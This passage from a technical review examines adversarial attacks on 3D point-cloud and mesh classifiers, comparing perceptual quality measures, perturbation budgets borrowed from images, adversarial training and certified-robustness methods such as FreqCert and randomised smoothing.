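Lou and colleagues mainly compare attacks on geometric scores. On PointNet with ModelNet40, HiT-ADV's difference in curvature standard deviation was 0.47, half that of the next best attack. On uniformity it was barely ahead of GeoA3 (0.288 against 0.292), and three attacks had a smaller distance between neighbouring points. When they removed the penalty that matches the width of the deformation to the surface, the curvature score almost doubled to 0.88, while the other two scores rose by only 2 and 4 per cent. HiT-ADV's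 clearest advantage is therefore on a score that uses the same curvature variation as the attack.

Viewers in the CageAttack study chose HiT-ADV more often than three other attacks. But HiT-ADV moves neighbouring points together, so the preference could come from smoothness alone. Researchers could test whether the region matters too by applying the same deformation to a complicated region and a plain one, then asking viewers which one they notice.

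Xiao and colleagues found that MeshAdv also concentrates its changes in strongly curved regions such as edges, especially near the camera. They attribute this to small movements there changing the normals, and so the brightness of the image, more than elsewhere. A given movement may therefore be most visible in these regions. People would overlook it only if the surrounding surface were irregular enough to hide it.

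### Quality measures fitted to human ratings

Vision researchers call this effect masking, in which one visual pattern makes another harder to see. Graphics researchers have studied it on surfaces because compressing, simplifying or watermarking a mesh changes its shape. To predict how visible the damage will be, developers ask people to rate damaged models and look for a measure that agrees with the average ratings, or opinion scores.

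Some of this work assumed, as the smooth attacks do, that people are more sensitive to changes in smoothness than to movement. According to Lavoué, Karni and Gotsman combined vertex displacement with the change in each vertex's position relative to its neighbours, and Sorkine and colleagues later gave the relative change more weight because of this assumption.

Lavoué illustrates the weakness of plain distances with five distorted versions of a 3D horse model. All have the same root-mean-square distance from the original, but their visual quality ranges from very good to very poor. His measure, MSDM2, gives 0.14 for one watermark, 0.40 for smoothing, 0.51 for another watermark, 0.62 for a reduction from 113,000 vertices to 800, and 0.84 for random noise.

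MSDM2 adapts a widely used measure for images, which compares brightness in small windows, and uses mean curvature in place of brightness. It matches each vertex v of the damaged mesh to the nearest point $\hat v$ on the original surface. It then compares the curvature in a small ball around v with the curvature at the matching points:

$$L = \frac{|\mu_v-\mu_{\hat v}|}{\max(\mu_v,\mu_{\hat v})+K}, \quad C = \frac{|\sigma_v-\sigma_{\hat v}|}{\max(\sigma_v,\sigma_{\hat v})+K}, \quad S = \frac{|\sigma_v\sigma_{\hat v}-\sigma_{v\hat v}|}{\sigma_v\sigma_{\hat v}+K}.$$

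Here μ is the average curvature in the neighbourhood, σ its standard deviation and $\sigma_{v\hat v}$ the covariance between the two surfaces. All three give more weight to points near the centre. K is a constant that keeps the denominators away from zero. L measures the change in average curvature, C the change in roughness, and S the change in the pattern of bumps. MSDM2 repeats the calculation for balls with radii of 1, 1.5 and 2 per cent of the object's longest dimension and combines the results. It also compares the meshes in the opposite direction and averages the two scores.

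On a database of simplified meshes, MSDM2 had a correlation of 79.6 per cent with people's ratings. When Lavoué estimated curvature only from the triangles that touch each vertex, the correlation fell to 36.6 per cent. The cotangent formula for curvature distortion uses the same triangles. The problem may be smaller for mesh attacks, because they preserve the connectivity and simplification changes it, but estimating curvature from a wider neighbourhood would be safer.

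Meynet and colleagues, including Lavoué, later extended the approach to point clouds. *Joint Geometry and Color Projection-based Point Cloud Quality Metric* (2021) describes PC-MSDM, which compares local curvature statistics, and the Point Cloud Quality Metric (PCQM), which adds five colour features. PCQM fits a curved surface to the damaged cloud around each point and compares the average, contrast and structure of the curvature. The final score is a weighted sum, and according to *Performance analysis of Deep Learning-based Lossy Point Cloud Geometry Compression Coding Solutions* (2024), PCQM's developers obtained the weights by logistic regression. *Point Cloud Objective Quality* (2025), a benchmark of quality measures, still includes PCQM.

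Plain distances sometimes agree fairly well with people's ratings. *A Point-to-Distribution Joint Geometry and Color Metric for Point Cloud Quality Assessment* (2021) compares several measures on point clouds compressed with V-PCC, which packs pieces of the surface into video frames, and G-PCC, which encodes the geometry directly. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with opinion scores, where 100 per cent would mean that both put the clouds in the same order.

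| Measure | Both methods (%) | V-PCC only (%) | G-PCC only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance to the nearest point | 79.7 | 28.2 | 83.9 |
| distance to the local tangent plane | 83.8 | 55.3 | 87.3 |
| Hausdorff distance without the farthest 2% of points | 86.9 | 57.3 | 89.9 |
| distance relative to the local spread of points | 89.0 | 70.6 | 90.4 |

The last measure, which the paper itself proposes, divides a displacement by the spread of the points around it, so the same movement counts for less where the surface is irregular, much as masking would suggest. All four measures do worse on V-PCC alone, where the ordinary distance to the nearest point has little relation to the ratings. A measure that works across very different kinds of damage can therefore fail within one kind, which matters when comparing attacks that leave similar damage. The ratings may also reflect damage to colour, which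 can mask damage to shape.

Attack papers still tend to treat plain distances as measures of perception. In 2026, *PWAVEP* described the Chamfer and earth mover's distances as standard ways to quantify "perceptual distances".

### Masking and the unweighted average

Curvature distortion has no allowance for masking. Suppose that an attacker adds random curvature changes with a standard deviation of 3 to two patches of a surface. One patch is smooth, with constant curvature, and the curvature of the other already varies with a standard deviation of 10. With K = 1, the measures are as follows:

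| Measure | Smooth patch | Rough patch |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature distortion | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| L, average bending | 0 | 0 |
| C, roughness | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| S, pattern of bumps | 0 | 0.04 |

The new changes raise the standard deviation from 0 to 3 on the smooth patch but only from 10 to 10.4 on the rough one. MSDM2 therefore rates them as conspicuous on the smooth patch and almost invisible on the rough one, while curvature distortion counts them equally. If masking works as MSDM2 models it, an unweighted average overstates changes to hair or fur relative to those on a forehead or a tabletop. One attack could then have a lower curvature distortion than another and still be easier to notice.

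Dividing each difference by the original curvature would keep thin parts from dominating the score, and the constant K would also keep this division stable on flat regions. K needs the same units as curvature, so the shapes must have a common size. Lavoué normalises curvature by the size of the model.

Averaging over the whole surface is another difference. MSDM2 uses Minkowski pooling, which raises each local value $d_i$ to a power p, averages the results over the n vertices and takes the p-th root:

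$$D = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 1, this score is the ordinary average. If 1 per cent of the vertices have a distortion of 1 and the rest have none, the score is 0.01 with p = 1 and 0.22 with p = 3. Larger exponents therefore give more weight to distortion concentrated in a small area, such as a crumpled ear or hand.

However, MSDM2 can't simply replace curvature distortion. Like GeoA3, it matches nearest points, which can fail when a part such as an arm moves far. Lavoué notes that matching articulated shapes is a much harder problem. A mesh attack keeps the vertex numbering, so researchers could match vertices by number instead and calculate the local statistics from those pairs.

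The human ratings behind such measures cover damage from compression, noise and similar processing, which is not designed to exploit weaknesses in a quality measure. An attacker who minimised MSDM2 would push changes into rough regions until the score no longer reflected what people see. The ratings also describe how good a damaged model looks compared with a reference, so they give little guidance on whether a body in a slightly different pose would look ordinary to someone who had never seen the original.

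## Surface budgets compared with pixel norms

MSDM2 adapts a measure designed for images, and the norms that limit most attacks on 3D shapes also come from images. For small colour images, a common L-infinity limit is 8/255, which Mądry and colleagues used. The attacker may then change each red, green and blue value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What a pixel budget takes for granted

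This limit relies on three properties of images. First, all images of one size share a grid, so the attacker changes only the values at fixed positions. Second, the values have a bounded range, so a change of 0.031 is the same size in every image, and no attack can go beyond black or white. Third, each pixel in the altered image corresponds to the pixel in the same row and column of the original.

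An image attack changes pixel values on a fixed grid. Mariani and colleagues keep the mesh's connectivity fixed by analogy with the pixel grid, but they assume no signal on the surface, such as colour. Their attack instead moves the mesh's vertices, which changes the shape of the surface.

| | Pixel values | Surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared grid | yes, for all images of one size | no: each mesh has its own edges, and a point cloud has none |
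| Bounded range | yes, from black to white | only for the original after scaling; altered points can leave the range |
| Free correspondence | yes | only while the attacker just moves existing points |
| Units | share of full brightness | length, which depends on how the shapes are scaled |
| Resolution | four times as many pixels double the L2 norm of the same change | four times as many points do the same |
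| Changes that keep the object but alter the numbers | shifting, rotating or relighting the picture | moving or rotating the object, reordering its points, sampling it afresh |

An L-infinity limit on coordinates also depends on how the object is oriented, because x, y and z, unlike red, green and blue, have no fixed meaning. Under a limit of 0.05, a point can move by 0.087 if it moves equally along all three axes. If the object were turned so that the same movement ran along the x axis, it would exceed the limit. Limiting the Euclidean distance that each point moves avoids this problem.

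### Two inputs with 3,072 numbers

A 32-by-32 colour image and a cloud of 1,024 points each consist of 3,072 numbers. In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) trained and tested networks on ModelNet40 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 on coordinates that run from −1 to 1. They chose this limit empirically.

That range doesn't fully determine the scale. The corners of a cube that spans −1 to 1 on each axis are 1.73 from its centre, so shrinking the cube into a ball of radius 1 would turn a limit of 0.05 into 0.029. For a sphere, the two scalings agree. *PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) describes scaling shapes to a cube with edges of length 2 and cites PointNet for this, although Qi and colleagues scaled PointNet's shapes to a sphere of radius 1. The two descriptions may well refer to the same data, so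 the comparison below assumes a unit ball.

| | Image at 8/255 | Cloud at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each number | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Limit as a share of the range | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Largest possible L2 change | 1.74 | 2.77 |
| The same, divided by the range | 1.74 | 1.39 |
| Largest change to one pixel or point | 0.054 | 0.087 |

The cloud's budget is looser by L2 norm but tighter relative to the range, so we can't tell from these numbers alone which attacker has more freedom. The effect on the object is more informative. Points spread evenly over a unit sphere are about 0.12 apart, so a shift of 0.087 can move a point almost three quarters of the way to its neighbour. If one point moves outwards by 0.05 and its neighbour moves inwards by 0.05, the surface between them tilts by about 40 degrees. Changing two neighbouring pixels in opposite directions adds a brightness difference of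 only 6 per cent of the range.

A limit on the total L2 norm lets an attacker concentrate the whole change in one pixel or point. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73, which is just within a budget of 1.74. A budget of 2.77 would let the attacker move a single point farther than the diameter of the ball.

Other papers on ModelNet40 use much larger limits than 0.05. Tang and colleagues' transfer attack CoSA has a limit of 0.18. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) trains eight networks on attacks with a limit of 0.20 per coordinate, which lets a point move 0.35, or almost three times the spacing. Its "hybrid" training combines this limit with budgets of 200 added points and 300 deleted points. Robust accuracies from these papers are therefore not comparable, even though the papers use the same dataset and norm.

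### Why pixel noise can hide

Wen and colleagues argue that small norms suit images because an image's strong patterns overwhelm adversarial noise, which is weak, varies from pixel to pixel and forms no meaningful pattern of its own. A bare point cloud has no texture or shading to mask stray points, so they stand out. They conclude that limiting changes to coordinates doesn't make those changes imperceptible in a shape the way limiting changes to pixel values does in an image.

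They illustrate the contrast with attacked images and attacked point clouds of the same kinds of object. This comparison can't isolate the effect of masking, because the attacks target different networks and the changes aren't matched in size. Irregular surfaces can also hide changes, so the argument is strongest for smooth, untextured objects. A mesh with a printed pattern lies somewhere between those objects and pictures.

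Viewers see the altered values directly in an image, but on a shaded surface they see changes in slope. If an attacker adds a ripple with a height of 0.01 and a wavelength of 2 to a flat surface lit at 45 degrees, the surface tilts by at most 1.8 degrees and its brightness changes by about 3 per cent. With a wavelength of 0.24, the surface tilts by almost 15 degrees, which makes parts of it 22 per cent brighter and others 29 per cent darker. A brightness ripple added to an image has the same strength at either wavelength.

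This supports Mariani and colleagues' expectation that smooth changes are hard to see on surfaces that people expect to deform. They also suggest, without testing this, that smooth changes may be easier to spot in images, for example as a colour gradient. But people also overlook gradual changes in brightness, such as uneven lighting on a wall. The contrast may come more from rough changes being conspicuous on surfaces than from smooth ones being conspicuous in images.

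Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that closeness in an Lp-norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It isn't necessary because two images can be far apart in the norm and still look almost the same. For example, if a picture has a black left half and a white right half, shifting the edge by one pixel changes 32 pixels completely. The L-infinity change is 1, 32 times the usual limit, and the L2 change is 9.8, but the picture barely looks different. Closeness isn't sufficient either, because the single white pixel stays within an L2 limit of 1.74 and anyone can see it.

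Image researchers have also looked for substitutes for pixel norms, such as the Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score, which compares illumination, contrast and structure region by region. Wen and colleagues consider it no better suited to point clouds than the norms are. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) question whether real attackers would have to keep their changes small at all.

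These criticisms weaken the contrast that Wen and colleagues draw but don't remove it. A low enough L-infinity limit keeps an image looking the same, and on a grid the threshold varies fairly little between images. On a surface, the threshold also depends on how far apart the points are and whether neighbours move together.

### Comparing networks at a fixed limit

A budget can be useful without matching perception, since researchers comparing networks need a limit that is the same for all of them and takes little computation to enforce. In *PointDP*, Sun and colleagues use only L2 and L-infinity, partly on the grounds that Chamfer and Hausdorff distances violate the triangle inequality, which requires that the direct distance between two shapes never exceed the total distance through a third. The squared versions do violate it. For three single-point clouds at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared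 Hausdorff distance is 1 between neighboring clouds but 4 between the first and last. The unsquared Hausdorff distance satisfies the inequality. Curvature distortion does too when the vertices correspond, but it can be zero for two different shapes.

In adversarial training, the limit determines which changes the network learns to ignore. At each step of the 2020 study, Sun and colleagues ran seven steps of projected gradient descent on the training shapes. They then tested the networks with 200 steps, at the same limit of 0.05. Without adversarial training, PointNet's accuracy under this attack was 1.3 per cent. With it, accuracy depended on how the network combined the features of its points:

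| How PointNet combines the features | Accuracy on unaltered shapes (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum (standard) | 80.5 | 16.1 |
| Sum | 76.3 | 25.1 |
| Median | 84.6 | 7.5 |
| DeepSym | 82.7 | 33.6 |

The maximum passes the training signal for each feature to only one of the 1,024 points, and Sun and colleagues believe this makes adversarial training less effective. The median makes it hard to find strong attacks within seven steps, so the network trains on weak ones. DeepSym, their own design, sorts each feature's values across all points and feeds the sorted list into a small network. With 20 attack steps per training shape instead of seven, it reached 47.0 per cent.

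Even at a fixed limit, robust accuracy depends on the attack. The adversarially trained PointNet with standard max pooling kept 72.8 per cent accuracy against a single gradient step, but only 16.1 per cent against the 200-step attack. The same paper found that black-box attacks, which do not have access to the gradients, were weaker than white-box attacks. It presents this as evidence that the trained networks' robustness was not merely due to gradient obfuscation, in which gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist nearby.

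*PointDP* reaches the opposite conclusion about adversarial training on point clouds. Across a wider range of architectures, black-box attacks reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained networks to about 10 per cent. A benchmark that used only gradient attacks would have overestimated their robustness, even with a carefully chosen perturbation limit.

Defences can also change how large a perturbation an attacker needs. With DUP-Net, which removes outliers and fills in new points, accuracy stayed at 84.5 per cent when the attacker ignored the defence. A targeted attack that took the defence into account reduced accuracy to zero, but the mean L2 norm rose from 0.77 to 1.62. Untargeted attacks with an L-infinity limit of only 0.01 still reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4 per cent.

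### Regularisation based on the surface

Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, try to improve robustness without training on adversarial examples. They suspect that networks fail because small changes along a surface cause large changes in the network's internal features. Their method, Manifold-Aligned Point Recognition (MAPR), gives the network 17 extra numbers per point, including an estimate of curvature. It also trains the network to give similar predictions for a cloud X and a copy X′ that has been slightly rotated and jittered. The added loss is

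$$\frac{D(p, q)}{\lVert \Phi(X) - \Phi(X') \rVert^2 + c},$$

where p and q are the predicted class probabilities for the two clouds, D measures how much they differ, Φ collects the extra numbers, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The loss is large when the prediction changes much but the measured geometry changes little.

Most of the extra numbers that Alonso and colleagues call intrinsic and approximately unaffected by rotation don't fit that description. Twelve are coordinates averaged over neighbourhoods of different sizes, so they rotate with the object. Four are meant to describe the density of points, but they come from repeatedly averaging a list of ones, which always gives one with the row-normalised weights the paper describes. Only the remaining number estimates curvature, as the distance of a point from the weighted average of its neighbours. The theory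 about surface geometry may therefore explain less of the method's success than its name suggests.

The tests used eight attacks, including gradient attacks and attacks that add or delete points. Each cell below gives the average accuracy on ModelNet40 across the eight attacks, followed by the lowest accuracy under any single attack.

| Network | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) | MAPR (%) |
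|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 37.9 / 2.4 | 44.2 / 7.5 | 53.1 / 23.1 |
| PointNet++ | 42.6 / 9.3 | 49.1 / 11.9 | 69.9 / 47.5 |
| DGCNN | 45.6 / 7.5 | 66.0 / 42.6 | 65.7 / 43.6 |
| CurveNet | 66.2 / 0.4 | 71.5 / 2.2 | 74.1 / 42.3 |
| PointMLP | 42.9 / 6.3 | 56.6 / 10.2 | 72.6 / 50.9 |

A network's lowest accuracy across attacks matters more for security than its average, because an attacker can choose the attack. By this standard, MAPR's gains on ModelNet40 are impressive. On ScanObjectNN, the dataset of real scans, compared with ordinary training, MAPR raised every network's average accuracy, by 8.8 percentage points overall. But each of the five networks still had an accuracy of 14 per cent or less under at least one attack.

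On ModelNet40, adding the extra numbers without the new loss changed the averages by at most about 1.5 percentage points. The loss alone raised them by 4.6 to 8.5 points, and using both raised them by much more.

The comparison with adversarial training is hard to judge because the paper leaves its budgets unclear. Alonso and colleagues trained on attacks with an L2 limit of 0.05, but do not specify whether this applies to each point or to the whole cloud. If it applies to the whole cloud of 2,048 points, an evenly spread attack moves each point by only 0.001, and the adversarial training was very mild. They give no limits for the test attacks, but the L2 limit was probably much smaller than 1. An undefended PointNet kept 80.0 per cent accuracy under their L2 attack, whereas Liu and colleagues' ten-step attack with a norm of 1 fooled it on 90.1 per cent of shapes.

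None of the eight attacks is a query-based black-box attack like those in *PointDP*, so gradient obfuscation remains possible. However, training with MAPR takes about half as long as adversarial training.

### Which changes certificates cover

A certificate is a proof that no change within a budget can alter the prediction for a given shape, whereas testing with attacks can only show that those particular attacks failed. The budget has to be exact, and existing certificates for point clouds use three kinds.

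One kind of budget limits the number of points changed. *PointGuard* (2021) classifies many small random samples of the cloud and takes a majority vote. Changing a few points affects only the samples that contain them. *PointCert* (2023) gives a deterministic guarantee. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) attributes this to hashing, a fixed rule that divides the cloud's points into groups.

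Suppose such a rule assigns each point to one of 32 groups by its coordinates, and the groups vote 24 to 8 for "chair". Adding or deleting a point changes one group, while moving a point can change two, the one it leaves and the one it joins. If seven groups switch their votes, "chair" still wins by 17 to 15. The prediction is therefore safe against seven added or deleted points, or three moved ones, wherever the attacker puts them. This certificate covers a spike of any height made with that few points, but it doesn't cover a tiny movement of the whole surface, because that moves every point.

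Randomised smoothing certifies an L2 radius instead. It adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate, classifies many noisy copies and again takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the standard result guarantees the prediction within a radius of

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ here is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, the radius is about 0.5. In practice p has to include an allowance for sampling error. According to *PointCert*, the method covers attacks that move points but not those that add or delete them.

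*PointGuard* and *PointCert* compare the two kinds of guarantee by converting the radius R into a number of points. If each altered point moves by at most η, altering r points produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most $\eta\sqrt{r}$, so the guarantee covers $\lfloor R^2/\eta^2 \rfloor$ points. With R = 0.5, that is 25 points if each moves by at most 0.1, but none if a point may move anywhere in the unit ball. The conversion therefore favours methods that certify a count directly.

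### FreqCert and its radius

Zhou and colleagues propose FreqCert, an L2 certification method. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and keeps the first 128 vibration patterns of the resulting graph. It then assigns each point to the pattern in which that point is strongest, and draws 32 overlapping samples of 128 points, with each sample favouring a different frequency band. A network classifies each sample, and the most common prediction is the final class. On ModelNet40, the reported certificates reach a radius of about 0.12.

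The paper defines its budget as a limit on each point's movement but states its theorem for the total L2 norm. For 1,024 points, the total norm can be up to 32 times the largest movement of any single point. A total norm of 0.12, spread evenly, moves each point by about 0.004, which is less than half a per cent of a unit ball's radius. The earlier benchmark's limit of 0.05 allows a total norm 23 times as large as 0.12.

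There are stronger reasons for caution about the theorem. As stated, its radius depends on the graph's frequencies and on how close each point is to changing groups, but not on the network. Points can move without changing groups, and a sufficiently sensitive network could then change its answer for every sample. The radius also doesn't depend on how close the vote was, although a lead of 17 to 15 is easier to overturn than a unanimous vote. The guarantee would need further assumptions about the network's sensitivity and the vote's margin.

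The paper's two formulas also conflict. One gives the radius within which no sample changes its prediction, and the paper calls it tight. The other gives the radius when some points are allowed to change groups. When the number allowed is zero, both describe the same situation, yet the second radius is 64 times the first. Until someone resolves this conflict, the reported radii are better read as estimates than as guarantees.

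FreqCert's advantage over randomised smoothing is also doubtful. In Zhou and colleagues' test, smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified nothing beyond a radius of 0.02. By the formula above, that radius requires only about 52 per cent of the votes, so the smoothed network must have recognised almost no noisy shapes. *PointGuard* used the same σ because it made smoothing about as accurate as PointGuard's own method when there was no attack. The difference is probably because Zhou and colleagues' network had not learned to handle noise.

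*PointGuard* applied smoothing to continuous L2 changes in point clouds in 2021, and *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) uses smoothing to certify PointNet and DGCNN against such changes. Both came before FreqCert, which is also presented as the first known framework to certify point clouds against continuous L2 changes.

FreqCert did better as an ordinary defence. Under a gradient attack with a total L2 norm of 1.25, DGCNN's accuracy was 74.8 per cent with FreqCert, 70.6 per cent with IF-Defense and 68.6 per cent with DUP-Net. This norm is about ten times the largest certified radius, so the certificates don't cover attacks of this size.

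### Certificates for rotations

An L2 certificate treats a rotation as a large change. For a rotation by an angle θ, in radians, *TPC* (2022) bounds the total movement by

$$\theta\,\Big(\sum_i \lVert p_i \rVert^2\Big)^{1/2} .$$

For 1,024 points on a unit sphere rotated by 2 degrees, the bound is 1.1 and the actual movement is about 0.9, both well above FreqCert's 0.12. Accordingly, the standard smoothing certificate fell to almost zero at 2 degrees in a test reported in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*. For networks whose output is the same for every orientation, the paper's improved certificates can discount the rotation and apply the L2 budget to the remaining change.

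*TPC* certifies the rotation itself, described by an axis and an angle. It samples many rotations, proves that the prediction is stable in a small neighbourhood of each, and combines the neighbourhoods until they cover the whole range. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses random rotations as its noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, it certifies a radius of 0.17 radians, or just under 10 degrees, for a network that labels the parts of an object. Covering all orientations would require a radius of 5.4. The network was not trained for rotations, and its performance deteriorated quickly.

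### Curvature as a hard limit

Curvature distortion is not used in any of these ways in the papers that introduced and adopted it. Mariani and colleagues use it only to score finished attacks, and Wen and colleagues only penalise a related quantity. None of the certificates above limits curvature either. MAPR comes closest, because its loss scales the permitted change in prediction by a measured change in geometry. However, curvature is only one of the 17 numbers in that measure.

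A curvature limit is harder to enforce by projection than an L-infinity limit, which only requires clipping the coordinates, because the shapes it allows don't form a convex set. The average of two allowed shapes may therefore not be allowed. For example, rotating a sphere by 180 degrees about its vertical axis causes no curvature distortion, but averaging the original and rotated positions of each vertex collapses the sphere to a line segment.

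For small perturbations, a simpler method is to scale down every displacement by the same factor. The change in curvature is roughly proportional to the displacement, so if an attack has a curvature distortion of 6 and the limit is 3, halving every displacement brings it close to the limit. A few rounds of bisection on the scaling factor would close the remaining gap. This doesn't find the nearest permitted shape, so the attack may be weaker than the best one available, but researchers could still use it to compare networks at a fixed curvature distortion.

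A limit on curvature distortion would need a second limit on displacement. Without the second limit, the attacker could rotate the object or lengthen a capsule indefinitely without using any of the budget. A certificate would also have to guarantee one label for every shape within the budget, including capsules of any length.

An L2 certificate also cannot replace a curvature certificate. On a unit sphere with 1,024 points, a total L2 norm of 0.12 allows the radius to grow uniformly by 0.004, which produces a curvature distortion of 0.004. The same norm allows ripples of degree 10 with a distortion of up to 0.2, about 50 times as high. To certify a combined budget of curvature and displacement, researchers would need a proof that uses the smoothness of the permitted changes instead of treating each coordinate as free to move independently.
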